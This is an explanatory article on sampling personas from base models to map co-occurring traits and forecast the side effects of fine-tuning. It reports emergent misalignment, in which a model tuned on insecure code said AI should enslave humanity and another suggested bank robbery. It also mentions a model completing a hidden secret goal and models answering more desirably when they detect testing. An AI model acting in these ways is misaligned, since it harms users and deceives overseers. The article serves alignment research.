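# Using personas sampled from base models to map which traits go together, and to predict the side effects of fine-tuning

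## Base models, personas and the side effects of fine-tuning

Sampling personas from a base model is a proposed way to find out which character traits go together in a language model, and to predict what fine-tuning will change besides its target. A researcher has the model write in the voices of many different characters, scores each character on a list of traits, and finds which traits occur together more often than expected by chance. The resulting table is called a trait map. If the hostile characters also tend to lie, a developer who is about to train a model on hostile replies has reason to expect more lying, even if the training data contain no lies. Whether such predictions work is an open question, which became more urgent in 2025 when researchers found that training on a narrow programming task could make a well-behaved model broadly malicious.

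### Predicting text and modelling characters

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). To write, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and academic papers, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the product of this stage a "base model".

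A base model continues documents, which often contain people's words and actions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story completed by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, and David, who has long wanted the post himself, writes a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a passage well requires some model of what Linda wants, what David knows that she does not, and what a person torn between friendship and ambition tends to do. The same is true of continuing a forum quarrel or a politician's speech. Training a model to make such predictions rewards it for representing characters, or personas, whose tendencies persist from one situation to the next. A trait, or disposition, is one such tendency that a researcher can measure, such as honesty or hostility.

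A base model can serve as a crude assistant if a developer gives it a transcript in which a user talks to a helpful "Assistant" and has it write the Assistant's next turn. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Companies now also post-train the model, adjusting its weights on such dialogues until the Assistant's replies suit them. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, which uses scores to reward some answers and penalise others. The Assistant is the persona that the post-trained model writes as by default.

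Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen, usually small dataset. A bank might fine-tune a post-trained model on its own customer letters, for example. Many fine-tunes leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added numbers. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes as the leading method of this type. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, so that W becomes W + BA. A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns contains about 26 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it contains about 328,000. Because the adapter is separate from the original weights, a researcher can scale it up or down, combine it with others or remove it.

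Activations are the numbers a model computes from a particular text on the way to its prediction. They change with every token, while the model's weights stay fixed. The most useful place to look at them is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel between the network's layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, and every layer reads from that list and adds its result back. At any depth, the list is therefore the sum of the token's starting values and the output of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A direction in the residual stream is a pattern of values across those entries. Because layers add their results to the list, a researcher can add a direction in the same way and see how the model's writing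 changes. Persona vectors are directions that correspond to traits.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their account of AI assistants on 23 February 2026. They claim no originality for its parts, since other writers had described language models as simulators of characters from 2022 on. Their contribution was to state the idea as a model with consequences. Pre-training, on this view, gives a model a distribution over personas drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then shifts the distribution. For a training example with input x and response y, every hypothesis h about the Assistant's character gains weight if it made y likely and loses weight if it did not:

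P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h)

This is Bayes' rule, with the training example as the evidence. Post-training still leaves a distribution over personas, though a narrower one, and the character it describes largely determines how the assistant behaves. To predict a training example's effect, a developer should therefore ask what sort of character would give that response to that input.

The persona selection model does not imply that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. Post-training can teach new capabilities. For example, no character in the pre-training text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the model has to learn that the Assistant knows it. The Assistant also need not be one coherent person across all contexts. The text of a conversation narrows the distribution of personas further, which is how the persona selection model explains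 jailbreaks that open with many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Models sometimes drop out of character, and they can portray the Assistant clumsily.

On that last matter they describe a range of views and do not settle on one. At one end the model is like a neutral operating system on which the Assistant runs, and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the character. At the other end the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, an image that circulates online as the "shoggoth". Between the two lies a "router", some simple learned mechanism that picks which persona to write as. An example in their appendix|

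 shows why the router matters for a trait map. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows the news up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and suppose a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies. It could also learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying at all. A map of traits would lead one to expect a general loss of honesty, and the expectation would be right for the lying Alice and wrong for the switch to Bob.

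Some evidence suggests that post-training also affects what a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the user's turn. When heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes near-even odds. Because of such findings, Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of their view somewhat too strong. In that version, a fine-tuned model is still purely a predictor, and fine-tuning has only given it new evidence.

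### The insecure-code result

Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice for the *Nature* version of the study, reports that the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the training intended, and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues coined the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

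The 20% rate depends on the questions and the model. It comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected, and Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. In this line of work, a judge model, a second language model that scores text, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excludes gibberish.

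One control experiment suggests that the vulnerable code alone does not cause the broad misalignment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared. The new framing changed what the answers implied about whoever wrote them. However, Nadaf found no such gap between the two framings in the judged answers of a model with 14 billion weights. Training on bad answers that contain no code can also cause broad misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

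These side effects can be harmless. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said the US had 38 states. The persona selection model explains both results the same way. A person who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and a person who inserts vulnerabilities into code without being asked is more likely than most to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic.

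That explanation came after the fact. A commenter on the persona selection model at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that it would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so if the tuned model had stayed benign, the commenter argued, the theory's supporters would have counted that as confirmation too. Marks replied that the training examples look egregious, and estimated that about a sixth of them insert, unprompted, a command that gives every user of the machine access to a file. The commenter admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, but still wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

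The objection has force, but less if training works like Bayes' rule, because evidence then multiplies across examples. Suppose careless programmers outnumber saboteurs by a thousand to one, and a careless programmer leaves a hole in half of all tasks while a saboteur leaves one in every task. A saboteur is then 1,024 times as likely as a careless programmer to give ten flawed answers in a row, which is enough to outweigh the thousand-to-one odds, and Betley and colleagues trained on thousands of examples. These numbers are invented, and neither side of the exchange had real ones. But researchers can measure how the characters in a base model who write flawed code behave in other ways, and they can do so before anyone runs the fine-tune.

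### An argument in four premises

The case for forecasting side effects from sampled personas rests on four premises.

1. A base model has a stable joint distribution over the traits of the characters it writes.
2. Sampling characters and measuring their traits can recover that distribution.
3. Fine-tuning on a behaviour acts like conditioning on that behaviour, that is, like narrowing the population to the characters who would behave in that way.
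4. The structure survives into the post-trained model that the developer will tune.

If all four hold, the map predicts which untrained traits will move, and in which direction. In the simplest case, where traits vary together in a straight-line fashion, the prediction is a line of arithmetic. Let r be the correlation between a trained trait A and an untrained trait B across the sampled characters, and measure both traits in standard deviations. Then

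expected change in B = r × change in A

If hostility and honesty correlate at −0.5 across the sampled personas, a fine-tune that raises hostility by two standard deviations should lower honesty by one. The saboteur example shows how this prediction could fail. Thousands of uniform training examples may select very unusual characters, and a correlation measured across all the personas can be wrong for the extreme ones.

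A joint distribution records how often each combination of traits occurs, not just how common each trait is. The word "stable" in the first premise is harder to define. A base model needs some opening text, even if only a start-of-document marker, and the first page of a crime novel will produce different personas from the first page of a parish newsletter. A change in the share of villains between the two matters little, but the premise fails if hostility goes with dishonesty in one and with bluntness and candour in the other.

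A character's traits can be measured only by scoring what it writes, so bias in the scoring can distort the results. If a judge model gives characters lower honesty scores because they are rude, the results will show a correlation between rudeness and dishonesty whether or not the characters have it.

Most of the dispute is about conditioning. Nadaf separates two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the inference account, the training text serves as evidence about its author, and the model's revised picture of that author then affects everything it writes. On the accumulation account, training strengthens whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and the effects are broad because some of those directions also happen to govern unrelated behaviour. There is clear reason to expect a trait map drawn from characters to predict side effects if the inference account is right,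 but on the accumulation account it would do so only to the extent that the shared directions happen to follow the correlations among characters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that personas are a high-level description that correlates with the effect without explaining its mechanism. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's ability to model personas breaks down, in addition to any shift between characters.

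There is better evidence that the structure survives post-training. OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, on the base model underlying GPT-4o. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it grew more active in versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made misaligned. Marks and colleagues cite work in which fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. They caution that features inherited from pre-training may simply be easier to interpret, in which case current tools would overstate how much carries over. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared the effects of personas in base models and their trained successors more directly. It found that the effects generally kept their direction, but training changed the strength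 of some much more than others. A model could become more responsive to personas overall and less responsive to one particular attribute. That pattern is a reason to use a trait map to predict the direction of a change before using it to predict the size.

### The research questions

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with how advanced AI could cause suffering on a large scale, put the idea on its agenda over the winter of 2025–26. Warncke, Riché and Tan explain the reasoning in *A Case for Model Persona Research* (December 2025). They loosely define personas as "collections of correlated propensities" that a model picks up from its pre-training data. When training draws out some of the traits in a persona, the rest tend to follow. This would be useful where a developer cannot train directly for the trait that matters, for instance because no one can build test environments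 that are impossible to cheat in. They caution that the approach would fail for propensities that serve almost any goal, if enough optimisation pressure made these appear in any capable system regardless of its persona. They also think their picture of the Assistant as a recombination of existing personas probably fits instruction training better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

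In February 2026, *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026) listed two relevant questions among its project ideas. The first is which traits naturally correlate under fine-tuning, and whether a handful of dimensions could summarise a model's character as the "big five" summarise human personality. The second is whether the biases of a base model's in-context learning predict the biases of fine-tuning. In-context learning occurs when a prompt contains examples of some behaviour and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its weights. If a base model that has just read ten rude replies also becomes less truthful, the hypothesis is that fine-tuning on rude replies will have the same side effect. Warncke, Riché and Tan believe that this mechanism lies behind many of the surprising generalisations, and mention encouraging early results in toy models. They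 also warn that they had not tested most of their ideas against criticism.

### Four senses of "going together"

A claim that two traits go together in a language model can mean four things. Co-occurrence is the correlation between the two traits across sampled personas. Direction similarity is how close the two traits' directions are in the model's activations, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Steering coupling is how much one trait changes when a researcher adds the other trait's direction to the activations. Training coupling is how much one trait changes when a developer fine-tunes the model to show the other.

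Co-occurrence and direction similarity are measured with correlations and cosines, which are symmetric, so each gives a single number for a pair of traits such as hostility and dishonesty. Steering and training couplings can depend on which trait is changed. For example, training a model to be hostile might make it dishonest, even if training it to be dishonest would not make it hostile. Developers want to know the training coupling before they fine-tune a model, and they can measure co-occurrence, direction similarity and steering coupling by then.

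## Drawing a population of personas from a base model

To measure how often traits occur together, a researcher needs hundreds or thousands of characters, and a base model will not produce them on request. Given the line "Describe a hundred different people", it may continue with another exercise, because such lines often come from worksheets. The researcher instead has to write the opening of a document in which a character would naturally appear and let the model continue it, and every opening favours some characters over others.

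| Method | Sample opening | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended continuation | "I wasn't going to post about this, but" | People who post online, often with a grievance or a confession |
| Life story | "Question: Tell me about yourself. Answer:" | People who like to describe themselves, in a good light |
| Interview transcript | "Oral history project, tape 1. Asked about childhood, the speaker replies:" | Older, co-operative speakers with long memories |
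| Third-person sketch | "Everyone in the office had an opinion of Martin Hale. He was" | Characters with one striking trait, and the narrator's verdict on it |
| Few-shot dialogue | Three short conversations between strangers, then the first line of a fourth | Speakers who resemble those in the examples |

First-person openings tend to miss the traits that people hide. Liars seldom introduce themselves as liars, so their dishonesty will show only if the researcher then puts them in a situation where lying benefits them. In a character sketch, a form that researchers also use to extract persona vectors, the narrator can state that a character is dishonest. But narrators often pair certain traits, as with the bully who turns out to be a coward, and these pairings enter the trait map as correlations. With few-shot dialogues, the examples partly determine which personas the model produces. The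 fourteen helpful conversations in the early Assistant prompt would mostly yield other helpful Assistants.

### From silicon samples to life stories

The best-tested of these methods come from survey research. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They gave GPT-3, an early base model, short descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer questions as each of them. Because the descriptions came from real surveys, the sample had a realistic mix of ages and political parties even where the model's mix of speakers was skewed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes the early results as promising, since the answers approximated human distributions in many psychological and political domains.

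Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) reversed the order in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, having the model write a life story first and then finding out who the speaker was. They had OpenAI's base model davinci-002 answer "Tell me about yourself" and a few follow-up questions, and collected about 10,000 backstories. They worded the questions plainly because academic language produced more educated characters. The questions didn't specify the speakers' circumstances or feelings. In one story, a speaker in their sixties recalls going to school hungry while their mother spent the grocery money on roses, and describes the roses with tenderness.

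Moon and colleagues first searched each story for an explicit statement of the character's age, income or education. If they found none, they gave a model the story followed by the question, sampled 40 answers and kept the whole distribution. They always used this second method for race, gender and party. They then matched each human respondent to the character whose likely demographics fitted best, and gave the matched characters the survey.

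A single question rarely produces a long, coherent life story, so *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used a series of oral-history questions and kept all earlier questions and answers in the model's context. The transcripts averaged 2,500 tokens. Over that length, base models can contradict earlier facts or insert stray text. For example, a speaker born and raised in California may later claim to have always lived in another state, and sound credits or web code may appear mid-answer. A second model, the critic, rejected answers with either problem, and the base model generated new ones. This process produced about 40,000 stories. Using the critic reduced the distance between simulated and human survey answers by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones.

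The critic could distort a trait map by removing dishonest characters along with incoherent text, because characters who lie about their past also contradict themselves. Scoring a sample of the rejects would help check for this. Later projects have built on the method. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reused the interview procedure, and *Anamnesis* (2026) offers an open platform with a database of ready-made stories.

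### Sampling versus assignment

Sampling personas from a base model can reveal which traits naturally occur together, because the model's own probabilities determine the combinations. This information is lost when a researcher chooses the traits and has the model act them out. Suppose 1,000 sampled characters divide evenly into cruel and kind, and 400 of the cruel ones are dishonest, compared with 150 of the kind ones. Cruelty and dishonesty then correlate at about 0.5. If a researcher instead assigned both traits by coin flips, there would be about 250 characters with each combination, and the traits would correlate at about zero, whatever the model had learned.

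Assigning traits with realistic correlations does not help either. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI agents, samples its synthetic users' trait scores using correlations reported for human populations. This should make the users more lifelike, but a trait map computed from their scores would only reproduce the published correlations.

Setting some traits can also change traits that the researcher leaves unset. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) independently set six personality dimensions to high, low or unspecified in three post-trained models, which then filled in a 100-item questionnaire. The correlations among DeepSeek-V3.2's scores moderately resembled those among human scores. The two tables of correlations correlated at 0.43, compared with 0.56 between human populations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation with the human table was 0.06. Because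 the dimensions were set independently, the correlations among a model's scores must come largely from how it interprets the instructions and the questionnaire.

Feng and colleagues also used a form of contrastive prompting, changing one trait at a time. When they asked for less of a trait, the other traits moved in a roughly human pattern, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 in all three models. When they asked for more, the similarity fell to zero or below. An ordinary correlation would hide this difference because it gives one number for both directions.

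Moon and colleagues came closest to directly comparing freely written stories with stories generated to fit the demographics of particular respondents. In four of six comparisons, the free stories produced correlations between survey answers that were closer to the human ones. However, the two kinds of stories also differed in which type of model wrote them. Moon and colleagues used a post-trained model for the demographically matched stories because base models sometimes wrote stories that did not fit the requested demographics.

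### A population of what?

Given only a start-of-document marker, a base model writes documents in roughly the proportions of its pre-training data. Many of these, such as product listings and code, reveal little about a persona. Prompting with the opening of a novel produces fictional characters, the opening of a memoir produces narrators who resemble real authors as they present themselves, and the opening of a dialogue with an AI produces assistant-like speakers. Two traits can go together in one of these populations but not in another.

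Cruelty and intelligence seem almost unrelated among living people. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism, apart from a small negative correlation with one component of psychopathy.

*Ousiometrics* (2021) analysed ratings of 2,000 characters from popular stories on 464 pairs of opposite traits. The first axis of variation runs from fool to hero and includes stupid–intelligent, while the second runs from angel to demon and includes virtuous–corrupt. *Archetypometrics of 'Friends'* (2026) reports that the first six axes account for 74.6% of the variance. The first two axes are at right angles, so across fictional characters as a whole, wickedness gives little indication of intelligence. The relation may well be different within a genre. A thriller needs an antagonist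 who can keep outwitting the police, so a model that continues thrillers will probably make its cruel characters clever.

Biographies can distort the relation in the other direction, because they are written about people who stand out. In a hypothetical population, a tenth of people are brilliant, a tenth are monstrous, and the two traits are independent. If everyone with either trait gets a biography, all the subjects who are not brilliant are monstrous, while only a tenth of the brilliant ones are. The correlation among the subjects is −0.9, entirely because of how they were selected.

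Biographers' opinions may have the opposite effect, if they call the kings they admire both wise and just. In the early twentieth century Frederick Adams Woods graded about 700 royals and their relatives for intellect using the adjectives in biographical dictionaries, so his grades reflected the biographers' views. *An “American Galton”* (2025) describes his method as aimed at proving that heredity is the main influence on intelligence and morality. A base model learns from the same kind of adjectives. To find out what it has learned, a researcher can have it continue an obituary opening and a thriller opening, score the characters from both with the same judge model, and compare the correlations between traits.

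Personas can also be based on real texts. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model reads passages from various sources and infers several people who might have written or engaged with each. It cites earlier findings that personas grounded in long real texts match human trait distributions better than personas from temperature-based sampling alone.

When forecasting the effects of a fine-tune, it is safer to draw separate maps from several populations of personas and rely most on the correlations they share. Assistant-like speakers seem the most relevant population, since developers train the Assistant, but they vary less than people do, and some of their traits come from science fiction. When Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories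 of AI takeover. A map drawn only from assistant-like speakers could make a genre convention look like a general link between secrecy and ambition.

### Temperature, repeated samples and sample size

A model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ. The sampling temperature T determines how strongly the draws favour high scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at a temperature of 1 follows the model's own probabilities. Moon et al. and Kang et al. both used this setting to generate life stories. A lower temperature favours common kinds of character, which narrows the range of traits and tends to weaken the correlations between them. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, so characters may become incoherent before the population becomes much more varied.

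Any single text mixes a character's lasting tendencies with the luck of the draw. To separate them, a researcher can keep the life story fixed, sample new behaviour several times, and compute the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation that lies between characters. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight post-trained models write three self-introductions for each persona. For features of the language, the ICC ranged from 0.17 in MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, to 0.51 in Qwen3-4B. If a researcher averages k samples per character, the reliability of the average is

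k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would therefore take about twenty samples per persona for MiniMax-M2-Her and four for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B's introductions were consistent partly because they followed a rigid template, so high consistency is not always a good sign.

The number of characters matters too. With 100 characters, a measured correlation of 0.3 has a margin of error of about 0.18. With 1,000 the margin is 0.06, and with 10,000 it is 0.02. A map of 50 traits has 1,225 pairs, and even if no two traits were related, about 61 pairs would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Rare traits need the largest samples. If one character in 200 would sabotage a colleague's work, a sample of 10,000 characters would include only about 50 saboteurs.

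### Why post-trained models are poorer sources

Post-trained models are easier to ask for a thousand characters because they follow instructions, but when Moon and colleagues asked such models for a life story, the answers were brief and evasive. *Synonymix* (2026) generated long stories with the post-trained gpt-oss-120b and found that the facts differed from story to story, but the structure and style barely did. For example, several personas shared the same fluorescent lamp and kitchen floor.

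Xiao and colleagues call the loss of variety across a whole population persona collapse. They built 1,144 personas from combinations of 26 attributes, such as age, politics and hobbies, and had the eight models answer as each one. The answers form a behavioural trait matrix, with a row for each persona and a column for each question. On a 44-item test of the "big five" personality traits, they compared the matrix with the answers of 2,058 Americans, using three measures:

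- Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated persona nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close the respondent's human neighbours are.
- Uniformity is the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the points form clumps.
- Complexity estimates in how many independent directions neighbouring points vary.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity |
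|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Even Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage, had about half the human complexity. In such a population, traits that vary separately in people may vary together, so a trait map would show correlations that are too strong. MiniMax-M2-Her was varied enough, but nearly all of its variety lay outside the human range. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to close the gaps. The models that followed the assigned traits most faithfully also exaggerated them. In Qwen3-32B, personas with high and low levels of a trait were 13.7 standard deviations apart on average, while psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B was the most clustered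 model on the personality test but gave the most complex answers to moral dilemmas.

Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show that post-training caused the collapse. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide better evidence in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to draw repeatedly from stated distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured how much probability was misplaced. In three model families, the base versions had average errors of about 0.2, and the instruction-tuned versions 0.34 to 0.54. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of post-training. Further training of a Qwen base model on code, without instruction tuning, did not cause a similar increase. The base models also sampled imperfectly,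 and all of them failed on the two harder five-way distributions.

Raising the temperature does not fix this. On some tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer was over a million times more likely than the next (a gap of 14 units of log-probability). Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. Yet the same model could describe the distributions almost perfectly when asked. A developer could therefore ask a post-trained model which traits go together, but the model's behaviour might not match its stated estimate.

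*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in opinion surveys. It compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics. The base models answered as interviewees, and a judge model could use 79% to 87% of their replies. In every comparison, the base models' answers were closer to the human distributions than the post-trained models' answers were, though the post-trained models were generally better at estimating those distributions directly. Even at a temperature of 1.5, the post-trained models' replies shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' replies did.

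*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) followed OLMo-3 through its training stages and sorted its advice by the kind of persona giving it. With one judge model, the effective number of personas fell from 3.73 in the base model to 2.33 in the final one, but the size of the decline depended on which judge was used.

### How faithful are base-model populations?

Base models have distortions too. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, they shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their human size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in how much more favourably partisans rate their own party than their opponents rate it. For ratings of Democrats, the gap was 1.63 points in humans, 0.70 to 1.26 in base models given interview backstories, and 1.26 in GPT-4o. But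 GPT-4o's answers varied so little that its gap equalled 3.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 in humans.

*SimBench* (2025) found that base models simulate people more accurately than instruction-tuned models on questions where human opinion is divided, and less accurately where there is consensus. Individuals are harder to simulate than groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 predicted individual answers to a US social survey with 58.7% accuracy, while looking up the respondent's demographic group gave 58.9%. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Mean* that simulated surveys also weaken the relations between predictors and outcomes, the kind of relation a trait map records.

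Survey researchers want personas that match real people, but a forecast of fine-tuning needs the correlations the model has learned, including the false ones. If a base model's cruel characters are duller than cruel people really are, and fine-tuning acts like conditioning, then training on cruelty should make the model's answers duller too. The shrunken differences between groups of personas are harder to interpret. The model may have learned that groups differ less than they really do, in which case the small correlations are the right ones for a forecast. Or the opening may influence the later text too weakly to show the full correlations the model has learned. Longer and more consistent life stories should strengthen the correlations in the second case but barely change them in the first.

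## Measuring which traits co-occur across personas

Once researchers have a population of personas, they score each persona on each trait. The scores form a persona-by-trait matrix, a table with a row for every persona and a column for every trait. Because the columns may use different scales, the researcher subtracts each column's average and divides by its standard deviation. If zᵢⱼ is the resulting score of persona i on trait j, the correlation between traits j and k across n personas is

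rⱼₖ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ zᵢₖ / (n − 1)

Suppose carelessness about security averages 40 points with a standard deviation of 20, and contempt for users averages 30 with a standard deviation of 15. A burnt-out system administrator who scores 80 and 60 is two standard deviations above average on both traits, and so adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum used to compute the correlation. A cheerful hobbyist who scores 80 and 15 is two above on the first trait and one below on the second, and so subtracts 2. Repeating the calculation for every pair of traits gives a correlation matrix, which is the map of which traits co-occur. Two or three extreme personas can dominate the sum, so it helps to repeat the calculation with ranks instead of scores.

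### Questionnaires, judges and observed choices

In a questionnaire, the persona rates statements such as "I keep my promises". Base models often don't answer in the required format, but the researcher can put the statement after the persona's life story and compare the probabilities of the permitted answers. This takes little compute, but what a persona says about itself may not match what it does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether the mismatch arises because the questionnaires were written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items around 12 candidate dimensions of language-model behaviour and gave them to 25 models, but the scores still did not predict behaviour. The study compared whole models. Personas within one model might describe themselves more accurately, but a researcher would have to show that they do.

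Judge models score what the persona writes. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a judge to rate responses from 0 to 100 on 240 traits such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". It generated responses under prompts that encouraged each trait and prompts that discouraged it, and kept a trait only if enough pairs of opposed prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart. This check shows that the judge notices a trait when it is present. To map which traits go together, the judge must also tell traits apart, and the check does not test whether it gives the same acerbic score to two responses that differ only in how dramatic they are.

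The third method is to put the persona in a situation where the trait has consequences and record what it does. For example, a programmer persona might have ten minutes to get a website running and a password that it could paste straight into the code. The result needs little interpretation, and it resembles the behavior a developer wants to predict. But it also depends on knowledge, since a persona that doesn't know passwords should be kept out of code will look careless. A single choice is also weak evidence of a trait. If only a tenth of the variation in single choices is between personas, each persona has to make 36 choices before their average reaches a reliability of 0.8.

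*Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas* (Xiong) recommends combining established questionnaires with behavioural tasks and measurements of activations. For a map of 50 traits, it is probably most practical to use a judge for the whole map and observed choices only for the few pairs of traits that matter most to the planned fine-tune.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher scores 200 personas and finds a correlation of 0.40 between carelessness about security and contempt for users. If both traits follow bell curves, about 63 of the 100 most careless personas also fall in the more contemptuous half, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated. The standard error of the correlation is roughly

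(1 − r²) / √(n − 1) = 0.84 / 14.1 ≈ 0.06

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.28 to 0.52. The relation is very unlikely to be a fluke of sampling, but 200 personas leave its size uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

Noisy scores make correlations look weaker than they are. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects the persona's lasting tendency. If the reliability is 0.7 for carelessness and 0.6 for contempt, the standard correction gives

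r between the underlying traits = 0.40 / √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.62

Applying the same division to the interval widens it to about 0.44 to 0.80, and the true uncertainty is larger because the reliabilities are estimates too. If a fine-tune raises the underlying carelessness by two standard deviations, the predicted rise in contempt is 0.8 standard deviations with the uncorrected figure and 1.2 with the corrected one.

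### Correlations created by the measurement

The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. With the reliabilities above, errors make up 30% of the variance in one score and 40% in the other. If the traits were unrelated but the errors were perfectly correlated, the scores would still correlate at √(0.3 × 0.4), or about 0.35, which is most of the 0.40 in the example. The correction would raise this correlation to 0.53, even though it came entirely from errors.

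Some personas agree with almost any statement, and this yes-saying is one source of shared error. If agreeing always raises the trait score, these personas score high on every trait, and even opposite traits can appear to go together. To counter this, questionnaire designers reverse the wording of about half the items or make the respondent choose between two statements.

Social desirability works similarly, except that respondents favour answers that sound good. Personas that flatter themselves will claim to be honest, kind and diligent, so these traits will correlate in their answers whether or not they correlate in their behaviour. Feng and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models give more desirable answers once they can detect that they are being tested.

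Flattery can also remove the variation that a correlation depends on. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) had five post-trained models each write 826 personas from sets of questionnaire answers, and then had the personas fill in the same questionnaire. It includes a six-point "lie scale" with items such as "Do you always practice what you preach?", on which a high score suggests that the respondent is claiming implausible virtue. In four of the five models, the personas averaged about 5.9. The answers used to build the personas had the same problem, because GPT-4o had simulated them. On a second questionnaire, GPT-4o's personas averaged 4.73 out of 5 for conscientiousness with a standard deviation of 0.27, while their extraversion had a standard deviation of 1.49. When nearly all the personas are conscientious, the correlations between conscientiousness and other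 traits depend on a few exceptions.

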